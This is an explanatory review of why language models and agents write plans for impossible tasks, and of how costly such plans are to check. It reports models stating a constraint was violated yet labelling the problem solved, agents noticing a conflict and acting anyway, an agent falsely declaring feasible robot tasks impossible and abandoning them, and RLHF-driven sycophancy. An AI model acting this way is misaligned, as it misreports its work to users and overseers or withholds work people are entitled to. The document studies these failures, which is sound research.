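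Claude Opus 5 accepted impossible problems even though it could do the arithmetic. It solved all 20 possible beams, and when Yang and Wang asked it separately to calculate the limit, its answers were accurate enough every time. In one reply about a beam loaded 30% beyond collapse, it stated that the load exceeded the limit, gave the requested bending moment anyway and reported the problem as solved. Yang and Wang sorted 74 replies in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted an impossible problem. In 27, the model stated the violation or gave a limit below the load or speed in the problem. In 29, the answers fitted an altered problem that did have a solution, such as one with a stronger beam. The other 18 contained no sign that the model had compared the load or speed with its limit.

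Three of the four quantities requested in the beam problems don't depend on the stated load, so they have correct values even beyond collapse. In Yang and Wang's test of 20 new impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected 14 when the residual moment was the only quantity requested and 18 when the problem also asked for the other three. A single status has to cover all four quantities, so if Opus 5 had been reporting "solved" to avoid discarding three correct answers, it should have rejected more beams when the problem didn't ask for those three.

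Changing the question made a much larger difference. On another 40 impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer with one status. When asked only whether the beam could carry the stated load or the disk could reach the stated speed, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked the same question about beams, rejected all 20 impossible ones and none of the possible ones.

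A model that accepts an impossible task may therefore be able to recognise it as impossible. But Yang and Wang point out that the short question was a separate call, so it can't show what the model had worked out while writing the full answer. The short question is also unusually easy to pose here, because feasibility depends on comparing one number with one limit, and most project plans have no such number.

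### Requests that contradict the screen or the room

Agents that operate computers have to find what makes a task impossible on the screen. Some tests tell them how to report that a task cannot be done. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, with a prompt that told the agent to output "[INFEASIBLE]" if, for example, a required application was missing and the agent could not install it.

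*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on screenshots with instructions that the agent should not carry out. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as a request to save a file by clicking the delete button. Others contradict the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button is blue. For all of these, the correct response was to end the task and report a failure. GPT-5 chose the right action for 76.2% of ordinary instructions, but it ended the task for only 4.4% of the self-contradictory ones and 1.1% of those that contradicted the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended the task for 31.5% and 11.5%, respectively.

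GPT-5's rates rose to 50.6% and 48.4% when the agent was prompted to check for such conflicts first, with no loss on the ordinary instructions. As with Opus 5, much of the failure depended on what the agent was prompted to do. The same prompt helped some other agents very little.

The self-contradictory instructions are a debatable test of infeasibility. In one example, the user asks the agent to click the back arrow to reply to an email. That won't work, but the agent could use the correct button instead, as a human assistant might. The benchmark would mark that as wrong. However, this can't explain most of GPT-5's failures, because in about three quarters of the conflicts it performed the same type of action as the original, feasible instruction required.

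These were single decisions, with the conflict already visible. Huang and colleagues also made 50 tasks in which the conflict appeared only after several steps, for example when an item was missing from the page where it should have been. They tested only one small model on these tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of the conflicts correctly, or 12% with the prompt to check. This is only weak evidence about larger models, but real obstacles often appear partway through a task.

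Models that plan for household robots have a similar problem when a request does not match the objects in the room. *HEAL* gave 12 models from 2025 and earlier a request and a list of the objects in a simulated home, and asked them to write the robot's goals. In the hardest condition, the researchers replaced the whole scene, so a model might be asked to put soap into a washing machine in a room with only a table and a plate. The right answer was an empty set of goals. In the more complex of the two simulators, GPT-4o's goals still included 60.9% of the missing objects that the researchers checked for, compared with 40.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which included 61.9% of them with reasoning and 47.1% without.

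Even these figures understate the problem, because a model can avoid naming a missing object and still fail to refuse. When the washing machine was missing, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. When the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it, the model wrote that there was no cat and the goal could not be fulfilled, then instructed the robot to pick up some clothes. Huang and colleagues also found that computer-use agents sometimes mentioned a conflict in their reasoning and acted anyway.

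### Calling a possible task impossible

The older models tested made almost no false abstentions, but GPT-6-Luna, a newer model, wrongly rejected almost half of the possible beams and disks. In some of these replies it gave the wrong value for the limit, and in others it said the problem was too difficult.

Agents that learn from their own failures can also wrongly conclude that a task is impossible. In *Skeptic*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, as it wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. The model ran each program, read the results and revised it, and it kept a library of lessons for later tasks. Over two runs through 60 tasks, such as opening drawers and putting bottles into a basket, the agent declared an average of 21 tasks impossible per run, 19.5 of them falsely. The researchers counted a claim as false if the robot succeeded at that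 task at least 80% of the time in some other run or version of the system. The agent never recovered from the false claim on 14 of the tasks.

In one case, the gripper closed on empty air in front of a drawer handle, so the drawer did not move. The software correctly reported that the gripper had closed, and the agent concluded that something was mechanically blocking the drawer. It then gave up on a second task because it involved the same drawer. In another case, the agent measured a bowl instead of a plate. Because the bowl was 10.8 cm wide and the gripper opened to only 8.2 cm, the agent decided that the robot could not pick up the plate. In several of the other false claims, the agent also drew the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.

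A second copy of the model did not always catch false claims that a task was impossible. After a program failed all 15 trial runs, the agent proposed adding a lesson to the library that a top-heavy bottle could not be placed in the basket. The second copy also failed to place the bottle and approved the lesson. The agent relied on this lesson in the next task, which ended with no successes in 50 attempts. In other runs, the robot placed the original bottle in 88% to 100% of attempts. Sun and colleagues note that a repeated failure does not show whether a step is impossible or whether neither agent has managed it yet.

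Pessimism explained only part of the model's failures. On seven tasks that the model had always failed, the researchers removed the claims of impossibility from its library and required it to try three different strategies before giving up. It succeeded in 9 of 350 attempts. When they gave it strategies written by Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 342. The model could carry out a good strategy but rarely found one, and it had described tasks as physically impossible when it had only failed to find a strategy that worked.

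Giving the agent a log of what each action had physically achieved, along with stricter rules for the library, reduced false claims from 19.5 to 8.5 per run. The agent still made some false claims despite good evidence against them. For example, it declared that the robot could not turn a stove knob, although its program had worked in 12 of 15 trials. Nearly all the tasks were possible, so the study cannot show how well the model would recognise an impossible one.

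## Why do models offer a plan instead of saying no?

Claude Opus 5 accepted some impossible designs when it had to write a full answer, even though it could recognise them as impossible, so a lack of skill can't explain every plan for an impossible task. Researchers have proposed other causes in both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it, partly with tasks that a program can score and partly with people's judgements of which answers are better. The evidence for these causes ranges from a mathematical proof to guesswork, and most of the experiments used small models.

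### Errors from pretraining

In September 2025, Adam Kalai and three colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if every training text is correct. They reasoned that writing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. A model gives every text a probability, so it can also be used as a classifier that accepts likely texts and rejects unlikely ones. If the classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also make many errors when it writes.

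Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model writes a text from $E$. To test the classifier, take half of the examples from the training data and half at random from $E$. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of texts in $E$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate (the subscript is short for "Is it valid?"), then

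$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training data.

The proof of the inequality bounds the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make, each of which concerns half of the test. The first is to accept an error. Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors that the classifier accepts is no larger than the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The second is to reject a valid text from the training data. The total probability of the rejected texts differs by $\delta$ between the model's output and the training data. The rejected output consists of errors, which count towards $\text{err}$, and valid texts, which have a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, or $|V|/|E|$ in total.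 Adding the bounds for the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the last two terms are negligible, at least 40% of what the model writes is wrong.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could imitate the data better just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never make an error, but its $\delta$ would be large because its output would look nothing like the training data. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. Post-training can in principle remove them.

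The proof can apply to plans, since it doesn't require the texts to be statements of fact, and a second version covers answers to requests. For the delivery without a road, every plan is an error, and the valid answers are those that admit the problem. But the second version replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid answers to any request divided by the smallest number of errors for any request. For birthdays this ratio is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". An easy planning task can have an enormous number of valid plans, and then the ratio may be so large that the inequality is uninformative.

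The theory's best-known consequence concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same applies to isolated facts in a plan, such as the time of the last ropeway. But a model can work out from the rules whether the steps of a plan fit together, so a closer comparison is the same paper's example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Such errors should become rarer as models reason better, which fits the progress on planning competitions.

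The theory also leaves out errors that depend on circumstances the request doesn't mention. If nobody has told the model whether the road exists, the delivery plan isn't an error by the theorem's definition, even if the truck never gets to London.

The training text may be a simpler cause. People who write recipes, repair guides and itineraries mostly describe things that worked, so steps usually follow a question beginning "How do I". A model that imitates such text would learn to write steps too. This is a plausible conjecture.

 

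### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because of how developers score models. In most tests, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model must fix software faults and its fixes must pass a set of tests.

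Their alternative is to subtract points for errors. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with confidence $c$ then expects

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $c > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model that is 60% confident expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it expects 0.2 points and should answer. Under the usual scoring, both models should answer.

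Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to the tests that developers already use. They think a separate hallucination test would have little influence as long as the main tests reward guessing.

The arithmetic is certain, but it is not proven to explain how real models behave, which depends on how closely developers train them to do well on such tests. The arithmetic also concerns "I don't know", which is a different answer from "this cannot be done". If every task in a test is solvable, "this cannot be done" is always wrong, and a penalty for errors discourages it further. If some tasks are infeasible and the answer key says so, "this cannot be done" can earn a point even under the usual scoring. For hallucinated feasibility, the choice of tasks may therefore matter as much as the penalty.

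### Practice on problems that always have an answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects refusals. They trained four small models on about 40,000 maths problems, mostly from competitions, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

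Refusals were already uncommon before this training, and they nearly disappeared afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Refusals and wrong answers both received zero reward, but a guess was sometimes right and got a point.

The researchers then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a necessary condition, and reviewers judged about 87% of a sample to be correct. The table compares each model after standard training and after mixed training.

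| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable competition problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School maths correct | 2023 competition maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
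| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Refusals came back in three of the four models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused far more often than it had before any of this training. The smallest model needed a training mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to refuse about 90% of such problems. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on the 2023 competition, which has only 40 problems, and by less on most of the other tests. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. When half of the problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

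The results on factual questions don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge even outside maths. None of the factual questions could be answered, and the only answerable questions were about maths, so a model that refused every question outside maths would have looked just as good.

Missing information also differs from impossibility. One original problem describes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard. Someone erases one, and the problem gives the average of the rest and asks for the erased number. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1", so many answers fit. After standard training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, much as a delivery plan might assume there is money for fuel. The result doesn't show what the model would do if no answer fitted.

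Some evidence suggests a similar effect in larger models. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more on three tests. But in four of the six groups compared, the reasoning models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, not from large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

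Li and Ng also point out that training can get stuck. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every attempt scores 0, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. The same reasoning applies to a model that answers every impossible task with a plan. Even if the scoring program rejects every plan, the habit can persist, because the model has to answer "this cannot be done" at least occasionally before training can reward that answer.

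### Training with unsolvable problems

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, rewarded models for recognising that a problem has no solution. Their training set contained 348 solvable problems and 289 unsolvable ones. They made mazes unsolvable by blocking a point that every route had to pass through, then used a search program to confirm that no route remained. They also used number puzzles, graph puzzles, and competition maths problems with a contradiction added.

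A correct solution earned 1 point, and so did a correct "unsolvable". Calling a solvable problem unsolvable cost 0.5 points, and any other wrong answer earned 0. (A separate reward applied when a model said that a problem was beyond its capabilities.) Let $p$ be the chance that the problem is unsolvable, and $q$ the chance that the model solves it if it is solvable. An attempt is worth $(1-p)q$ points on average, and declaring the problem unsolvable is worth $p - 0.5(1-p)$. Declaring is the better choice when

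$$p - 0.5(1-p) > (1-p)q, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > 0.5 + q.$$

A weak model that solves 10% of solvable problems should declare a problem unsolvable when $p$ is above 37.5%. A model that solves 90% should do so only when $p$ is above about 58%, because it loses more potential points by not trying. Without the 0.5-point penalty, the weak model's threshold would fall to about 9%, and it would score best by calling almost every difficult problem unsolvable.

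If training contains no unsolvable problems, $p$ is 0 and declaring never pays, however good or bad the model is. That is a result about the reward. What models learned in practice was less uniform, as the shares of unsolvable problems they detected show:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 41.7% | 34.6% |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 62.6% | 68.8% | 4.1% |
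| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 44.4% | 4.2% | not reported |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 84.8% | 85.0% | not reported |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 81.5% | 74.2% | 46.3% |

The Llama model's results fit the formula. Training on solvable problems raised its success rate on them from 15.9% to 39.6%, but almost eliminated its ability to say that a problem had no solution. The same training made the Qwen models better at detecting unsolvable problems. One possible reason is that, without a penalty, a false "unsolvable" doesn't lower the reward on a problem the model would have failed anyway, so training would have done little to suppress that answer. Better reasoning may also have helped the models notice contradictions. With the penalty, the smaller Qwen model's detection rate fell to 4.2%.

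So training on solvable problems can eliminate a model's tendency to reject unsolvable ones, but it doesn't always. Including unsolvable problems in the training helped all three models. After longer training, Qwen3-4B detected 87.5% of the unsolvable problems. The share of solvable problems it solved also rose from 43.4% to 69.4%, so it was not just labeling everything unsolvable.

The training carried over unevenly to new kinds of problem. On logic puzzles outside the training set, detection rose from 69% to 87%. On the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order, it rose from 0% to only 15.8%. The 8-puzzle is a planning task in the strict sense, so training on a few hundred unsolvable puzzles may not fix hallucinated feasibility in general.

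### Training on human approval

Another part of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will choose, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF may favour plans because a request for a plan usually assumes that the task is possible, so saying no contradicts the person who asked.

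Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The same paper cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) become stronger after RLHF, and that earlier work had not fully explained how raters' choices lead to this change.

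*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes a likely mechanism in which the reward model learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and training then amplifies this bias. The paper also argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a rater's choice doesn't show whether they preferred an answer for being better or for being more agreeable. This seems too strong, since raters who knew that a task was impossible could prefer the answer that explained why.

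The approval explanation remains a conjecture for plans. A rater who sees a detailed plan next to a short refusal, and has no time to check either, may well choose the plan. But the evidence above is about opinions and medical requests, and a 2026 experiment suggests that approval training isn't the only cause.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research ideas from unsound ones. One experiment compared two versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one straight from pretraining and one after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The pretrained version recognised 19.0% of the unsound ideas and the tuned version 19.2%, while both recognised more than 92% of the sound ones. If post-training caused this optimism, the pretrained version should have been more critical.

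When prompted to judge more harshly, both versions rejected far too many ideas. The pretrained version rejected 98.7% of the unsound ideas but accepted only 3.4% of the sound ones. The prompt made the model less willing to approve ideas but gave it little ability to tell good ones from bad. These results come from one model, and judging someone else's idea is different from writing a plan. Still, they suggest that some of the optimism is present before training on rated answers.

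### Losing track of the situation

A model may also offer an impossible plan because it has failed to track what its earlier steps changed. To detect the error in "drive, load, unload", for example, it has to track that the truck has left Paris before the loading step.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested agents on moving objects between rooms, finding their way through locked doors, or calling software tools in the right order. After every step, the agent updated a written description of the situation, which the researchers compared with the true state in the simulator. They recorded when the description became mostly wrong and when the agent first attempted an impossible action.

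The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the point where performance collapsed, depending on the model and the environment, the description became wrong before the model chose an impossible action, typically two steps before. In most of the other runs, both errors occurred at the same step, and the impossible action came first in at most 3%. The descriptions were 79% to 88% accurate on average three steps before the first impossible action, and 37% to 46% accurate when it occurred.

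The decline could be sudden. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. When the dependencies between steps were simplest, its performance dropped sharply at about 14.

The order of events supports the idea that losing track of the state causes impossible steps, but the agent's design makes this result more likely. One call to the model updated the description, and another read it to choose the next action, so a wrong description would naturally lead to wrong actions. A model that writes a whole plan at once has no such separate record. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, and Song and Cai found that the point of collapse varied by model.

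Armony and colleagues attribute the many plans that fail at the first action to a lack of state tracking. Those failures are poor evidence for it, because the model has no changes to track before the first action. They more likely come from a misread starting situation, a misunderstood rule or a problem with the format.

In their comparison of prompts, 44% of satellite-scheduling plans were executable when the prompt included one worked example in prose, and 96% were when the prompt made the models write out the state as they went. The share of valid plans rose much less, from 10% to 17%. Across all domains, the same change raised executable plans from 34% to 57% and valid plans from 23% to 39%. Tracking the state seems to prevent many impossible steps, but a model can track it correctly and still produce a plan that doesn't reach the goal.

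Two other 2026 studies suggest the same, though neither isolates the effect of state tracking. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026) studied problems such as pouring exact amounts of liquid between containers. Removing the state-tracking part of its prompt lowered scores from 94.5 to 90.5 in one case and from 82.0 to 76.0 in another, but that part also contained all the arithmetic instructions.

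In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a conventional program tracked the state of a simulated home and allowed the language model to choose only possible actions. Most of the remaining failures came from misperceiving the room at the start, for example by overlooking a fork that blended into the tabletop. In one of the two simulators, 4.5% of tasks failed this way, and 1.0% failed after the system had a usable description of the room. The program both tracked the state and blocked impossible actions, so we can't tell from this study how much each contributed.

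Poor state tracking explains bad plans for possible tasks better than it explains the failure to reject impossible ones. A model that perfectly tracked the delivery problem with no roads would find that the truck cannot leave Paris. It would still have to work out that nothing else could get the package to London, and then say so even though it was asked for a plan.

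## When does checking a plan cost more than writing it?

A model that writes plans for impossible tasks would do little harm if the plans were quick to check. Most people expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one, as it is with sudoku. Solving a puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a completed grid takes a few minutes at most, because you only have to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

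Checking a sudoku is easier than solving one, but someone could fill the empty squares with random digits in about a minute without solving anything. A language model's plan may be a real solution or may only look like one, so the asymmetry discussed here is between the work of checking a plan and the work of writing it, whether or not the plan succeeds. Random digits are easy to reject because the first row will almost certainly repeat one, but the mistakes in a model's plan are often much harder to see.

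### Easy and hard things to check

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares the work of solving a task with the work of checking the solution. A sudoku solution is easier to check than to find. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any user can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, because the obvious check is to do the sum again. Some claims take longer to check than to propose. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

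The website example is less clear than it looks, because how hard something is to check depends on the property as well as the product. A user can see that photos load, but not whether a stranger could read their private messages. Similarly, anyone can see whether an itinerary includes every city they asked for, but they can't tell from reading it whether the hotels have rooms.

Wei also mentions Brandolini's law, which the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated in 2013. It holds that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. The law is an aphorism, not a measurement, and it has plenty of exceptions. A mathematician can often dismiss an amateur's proof of a famous conjecture in minutes, even if the amateur spent years on it. The law probably exaggerates the average effort of refutation, because people tend to remember the nonsense that was hard to refute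 and forget what they dismissed at a glance.

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a set of test cases for a program, which someone writes once and can then use to check any number of answers. He also proposes that AI is easiest to train on tasks that are easy to check, which he calls the "verifier's law". If he is right, models will improve fastest at plans that are easy to check, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be in plans that are hard to check. GPT-5.6's travel plans fit this pattern, since it missed unstated needs far more often than it broke the travel-time rule, but one benchmark is weak evidence for a general law.

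### Is checking easier in general?

Computer scientists have a formal version of the sudoku intuition. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that this belief only concerns problems that are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, since a program that prints a word and ends will suffice, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

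Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thinks people's intuitions come from everyday experience, such as finding a paper easier to review than to write. He compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the person who asked for it can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives an incomprehensible one can reject it.

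Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when the checker has to handle every possible input, especially when an adversary is looking for a way past the check. He thought reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He accepted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere, but argued that a correctly identified flaw is usually easy to confirm and that AI systems could do the searching.

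Another commenter objected that confirming a particular flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none. If someone fixes each flaw an AI reports until it reports no more, the user still needs a reason to believe that none remain.

Wentworth's argument applies to plans because reviewers don't choose what they have to review. People who write their own plans can stick to suppliers, tools and routes they know, whereas a reviewer has to judge whatever the model's plan includes. If training on human approval favours plans that look good to raters, it could have a similar effect to a mild adversary, even though the model usually isn't trying to deceive anyone.

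Christiano is right that a reviewer can turn down a plan without proving that it would fail. The same discussion shows how useful this can be with the example of a semiprime, which is the product of two prime numbers. A writer can easily make a large semiprime by multiplying two large primes, but a reviewer given only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it is one, because that generally means finding the factors. If the writer also supplies the two primes, the check is quick. Similarly, a reviewer can refuse to consider a delivery plan unless it comes with a booking reference or a supplier's quote. Because a model can invent those too, this only works if the reviewer can confirm them with the supplier.

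Sending plans back works less well when the task is infeasible. You can always make the pile of sand taller, but no revision can improve the delivery plan if there is no road, so each request only produces another plan to read.

### A simple cost model

A small calculation shows how these costs add up. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a plan has $n = 20$ steps and each has an independent chance $p$ of 2% of being unworkable. The probability that the whole plan is sound is

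$$(1-p)^n = 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67,$$

so about one plan in three fails, even though each step is 98% reliable.

A reviewer has to check every step of a 20-step plan to approve it, but can reject it after finding one flaw. If exactly one step is flawed, and each step is equally likely to be the flawed one, a reviewer who checks the steps in order will find the flaw after an average of 10.5 checks, compared with 20 checks for a sound plan.

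Before starting, the reviewer doesn't know which kind of plan it is. Someone who stops at the first flaw will make an average of

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \approx 16.6$$

checks per plan. Dividing this by the share of plans that are flawed, $1-(1-p)^n$, leaves $1/p$, which means 50 checks for every bad plan caught. If a better model reduced $p$ to 0.1%, only about 2% of plans would fail, but catching each one would take 1,000 checks. A better model makes bad plans rarer and also makes each one more expensive to find.

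Suppose getting a plan from a model takes 3 minutes and reviewing it in full takes 2 hours, at 6 minutes per step. One person who requests plans continuously can keep 40 reviewers busy. If the reviewers stop at the first flaw, the average review takes about 100 minutes and the number falls to 33.

It is unrealistic to assume that steps fail independently, since one mistake about the budget could spoil ten of them at once. For the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more plans sound and make the bad ones easier to spot. Review time matters even more, because if each plan took a minute to check, the work would not keep even one reviewer busy.

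Using the model can still save time at a ratio of 40 to 1. Suppose one person both requests and reviews the plans, stops at the first flaw and asks for a new plan after each rejection. On these numbers, getting an approved plan takes about two and a half hours on average, which saves time if planning by hand would take a day. Using the model is much less worthwhile when the person who requests the plan passes the checking on to someone else, or when the task is infeasible and no plan should pass.

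### Why real checks take so long

In formal planning, a validator can check a plan quickly, in a single pass, because someone has already written down what every action requires and changes. Most plans outside planning research are written in prose, so the reviewer has to work out these details.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, describes the work of checking a scientific paper. A reader has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, recover the unstated assumptions and check that the evidence supports the claims. Writers usually know how their claims depend on one another, but prose presents the claims in a single order and leaves out many of the connections, so every reader has to reconstruct them separately. If an AI system wrote the text, there may never have been a worked-out structure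 to recover. Ma argues this without measuring reviewing time. A project plan written in prose has the same problem. For example, "Install the equipment, then train the staff" leaves out that the training needs a room that the builders won't have finished.

Many of the facts needed to check a plan are also outside its text. For the hike on Mount Misen, someone had to look up that day's timetable to find out when the last ropeway left, because reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed it. That may take a minute, but a supplier may take two days to answer an email, and then the estimate of six minutes per step in the example above is far too low.

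Steps can also conflict with one another. A reviewer who checks each step separately could miss that two of them need the same truck on the same morning. A validator doesn't need to compare all 190 pairs of steps in a twenty-step plan, because it keeps track of where the truck is. A person can do the same, but only if the plan makes clear what each step uses and changes.

For some plans, the only reliable check is to carry them out. In the research-idea experiment by Si and colleagues, testing one idea this way cost an average of about \$2,660 in pay (\$20 an hour plus a \$600 bonus), before computing costs. Expert reviews of the ideas on paper cost less, but in most cases their scores were only weakly correlated with the scores given after execution. For the excitement scores of the AI's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, although with 24 ideas that could easily be chance.

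It is also hard to know when to stop looking. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Suppose the reviewer of the 20-step plan notices each flaw with a probability of 80%. If a full review finds nothing, the probability that the plan is sound rises from 67% to

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.92.$$

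A second review that is just as good and also finds nothing raises the probability that the plan works from 92% to 98%. It takes another two hours and adds 6 percentage points, where the first review added 25. The gain is smaller if the same person does both reviews, since people tend to overlook the same things twice. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on how bad failure would be, since an 8% risk is acceptable for a picnic but not for discharging a hospital patient.

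### One mistake is enough

A natural objection is that one decisive flaw is enough to reject a plan, however long it is, so nobody has to read the rest. The cost model supports this. If each step has a 2% chance of a flaw, the average number of checks never exceeds 50, even for a plan with a thousand steps.

Experienced reviewers can do much better than that because they don't have to check the steps in order. Suppose a plan depends on a part being in stock and on the ground being firm enough to build on. A five-minute phone call about the part has a 20% chance of ruling the plan out, and a three-hour survey of the ground has a 30% chance. Calling first takes 149 minutes on average, while surveying first takes about 184, because the call makes the survey unnecessary one time in five. In general, the best first check is the one with the highest chance of ruling out the plan per minute.

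This works well when the plan is bad and the reviewer knows where to look. Anyone who has driven to London would ask about the road before reading the loading instructions. It doesn't help much with a good plan, because the reviewer needs both the call and the survey before approving it. The error also has to be decisive. If a hotel in an itinerary is full, the traveller can probably book another one, so the reviewer has to make the change and keep reading. Plans with several small, repairable errors may take longer to review than plans with none.

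### Can AI do the checking as well?

The 40-to-1 ratio compares a machine that writes with a person who checks. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham argues that language models will make checking easier too. He predicts that documents will come with checklists showing, for example, that several models have confirmed the factual claims and found no contradictions. Mathematicians and programmers already do something similar when they run a model's proofs through the proof checker Lean or its code through a set of tests. Cunningham thinks that models may even be better at refereeing than at writing. He also points out that making ideas easier to produce and making them easier to check each increase the value of the other, since having many proposals is useful to someone who can quickly find the good ones.

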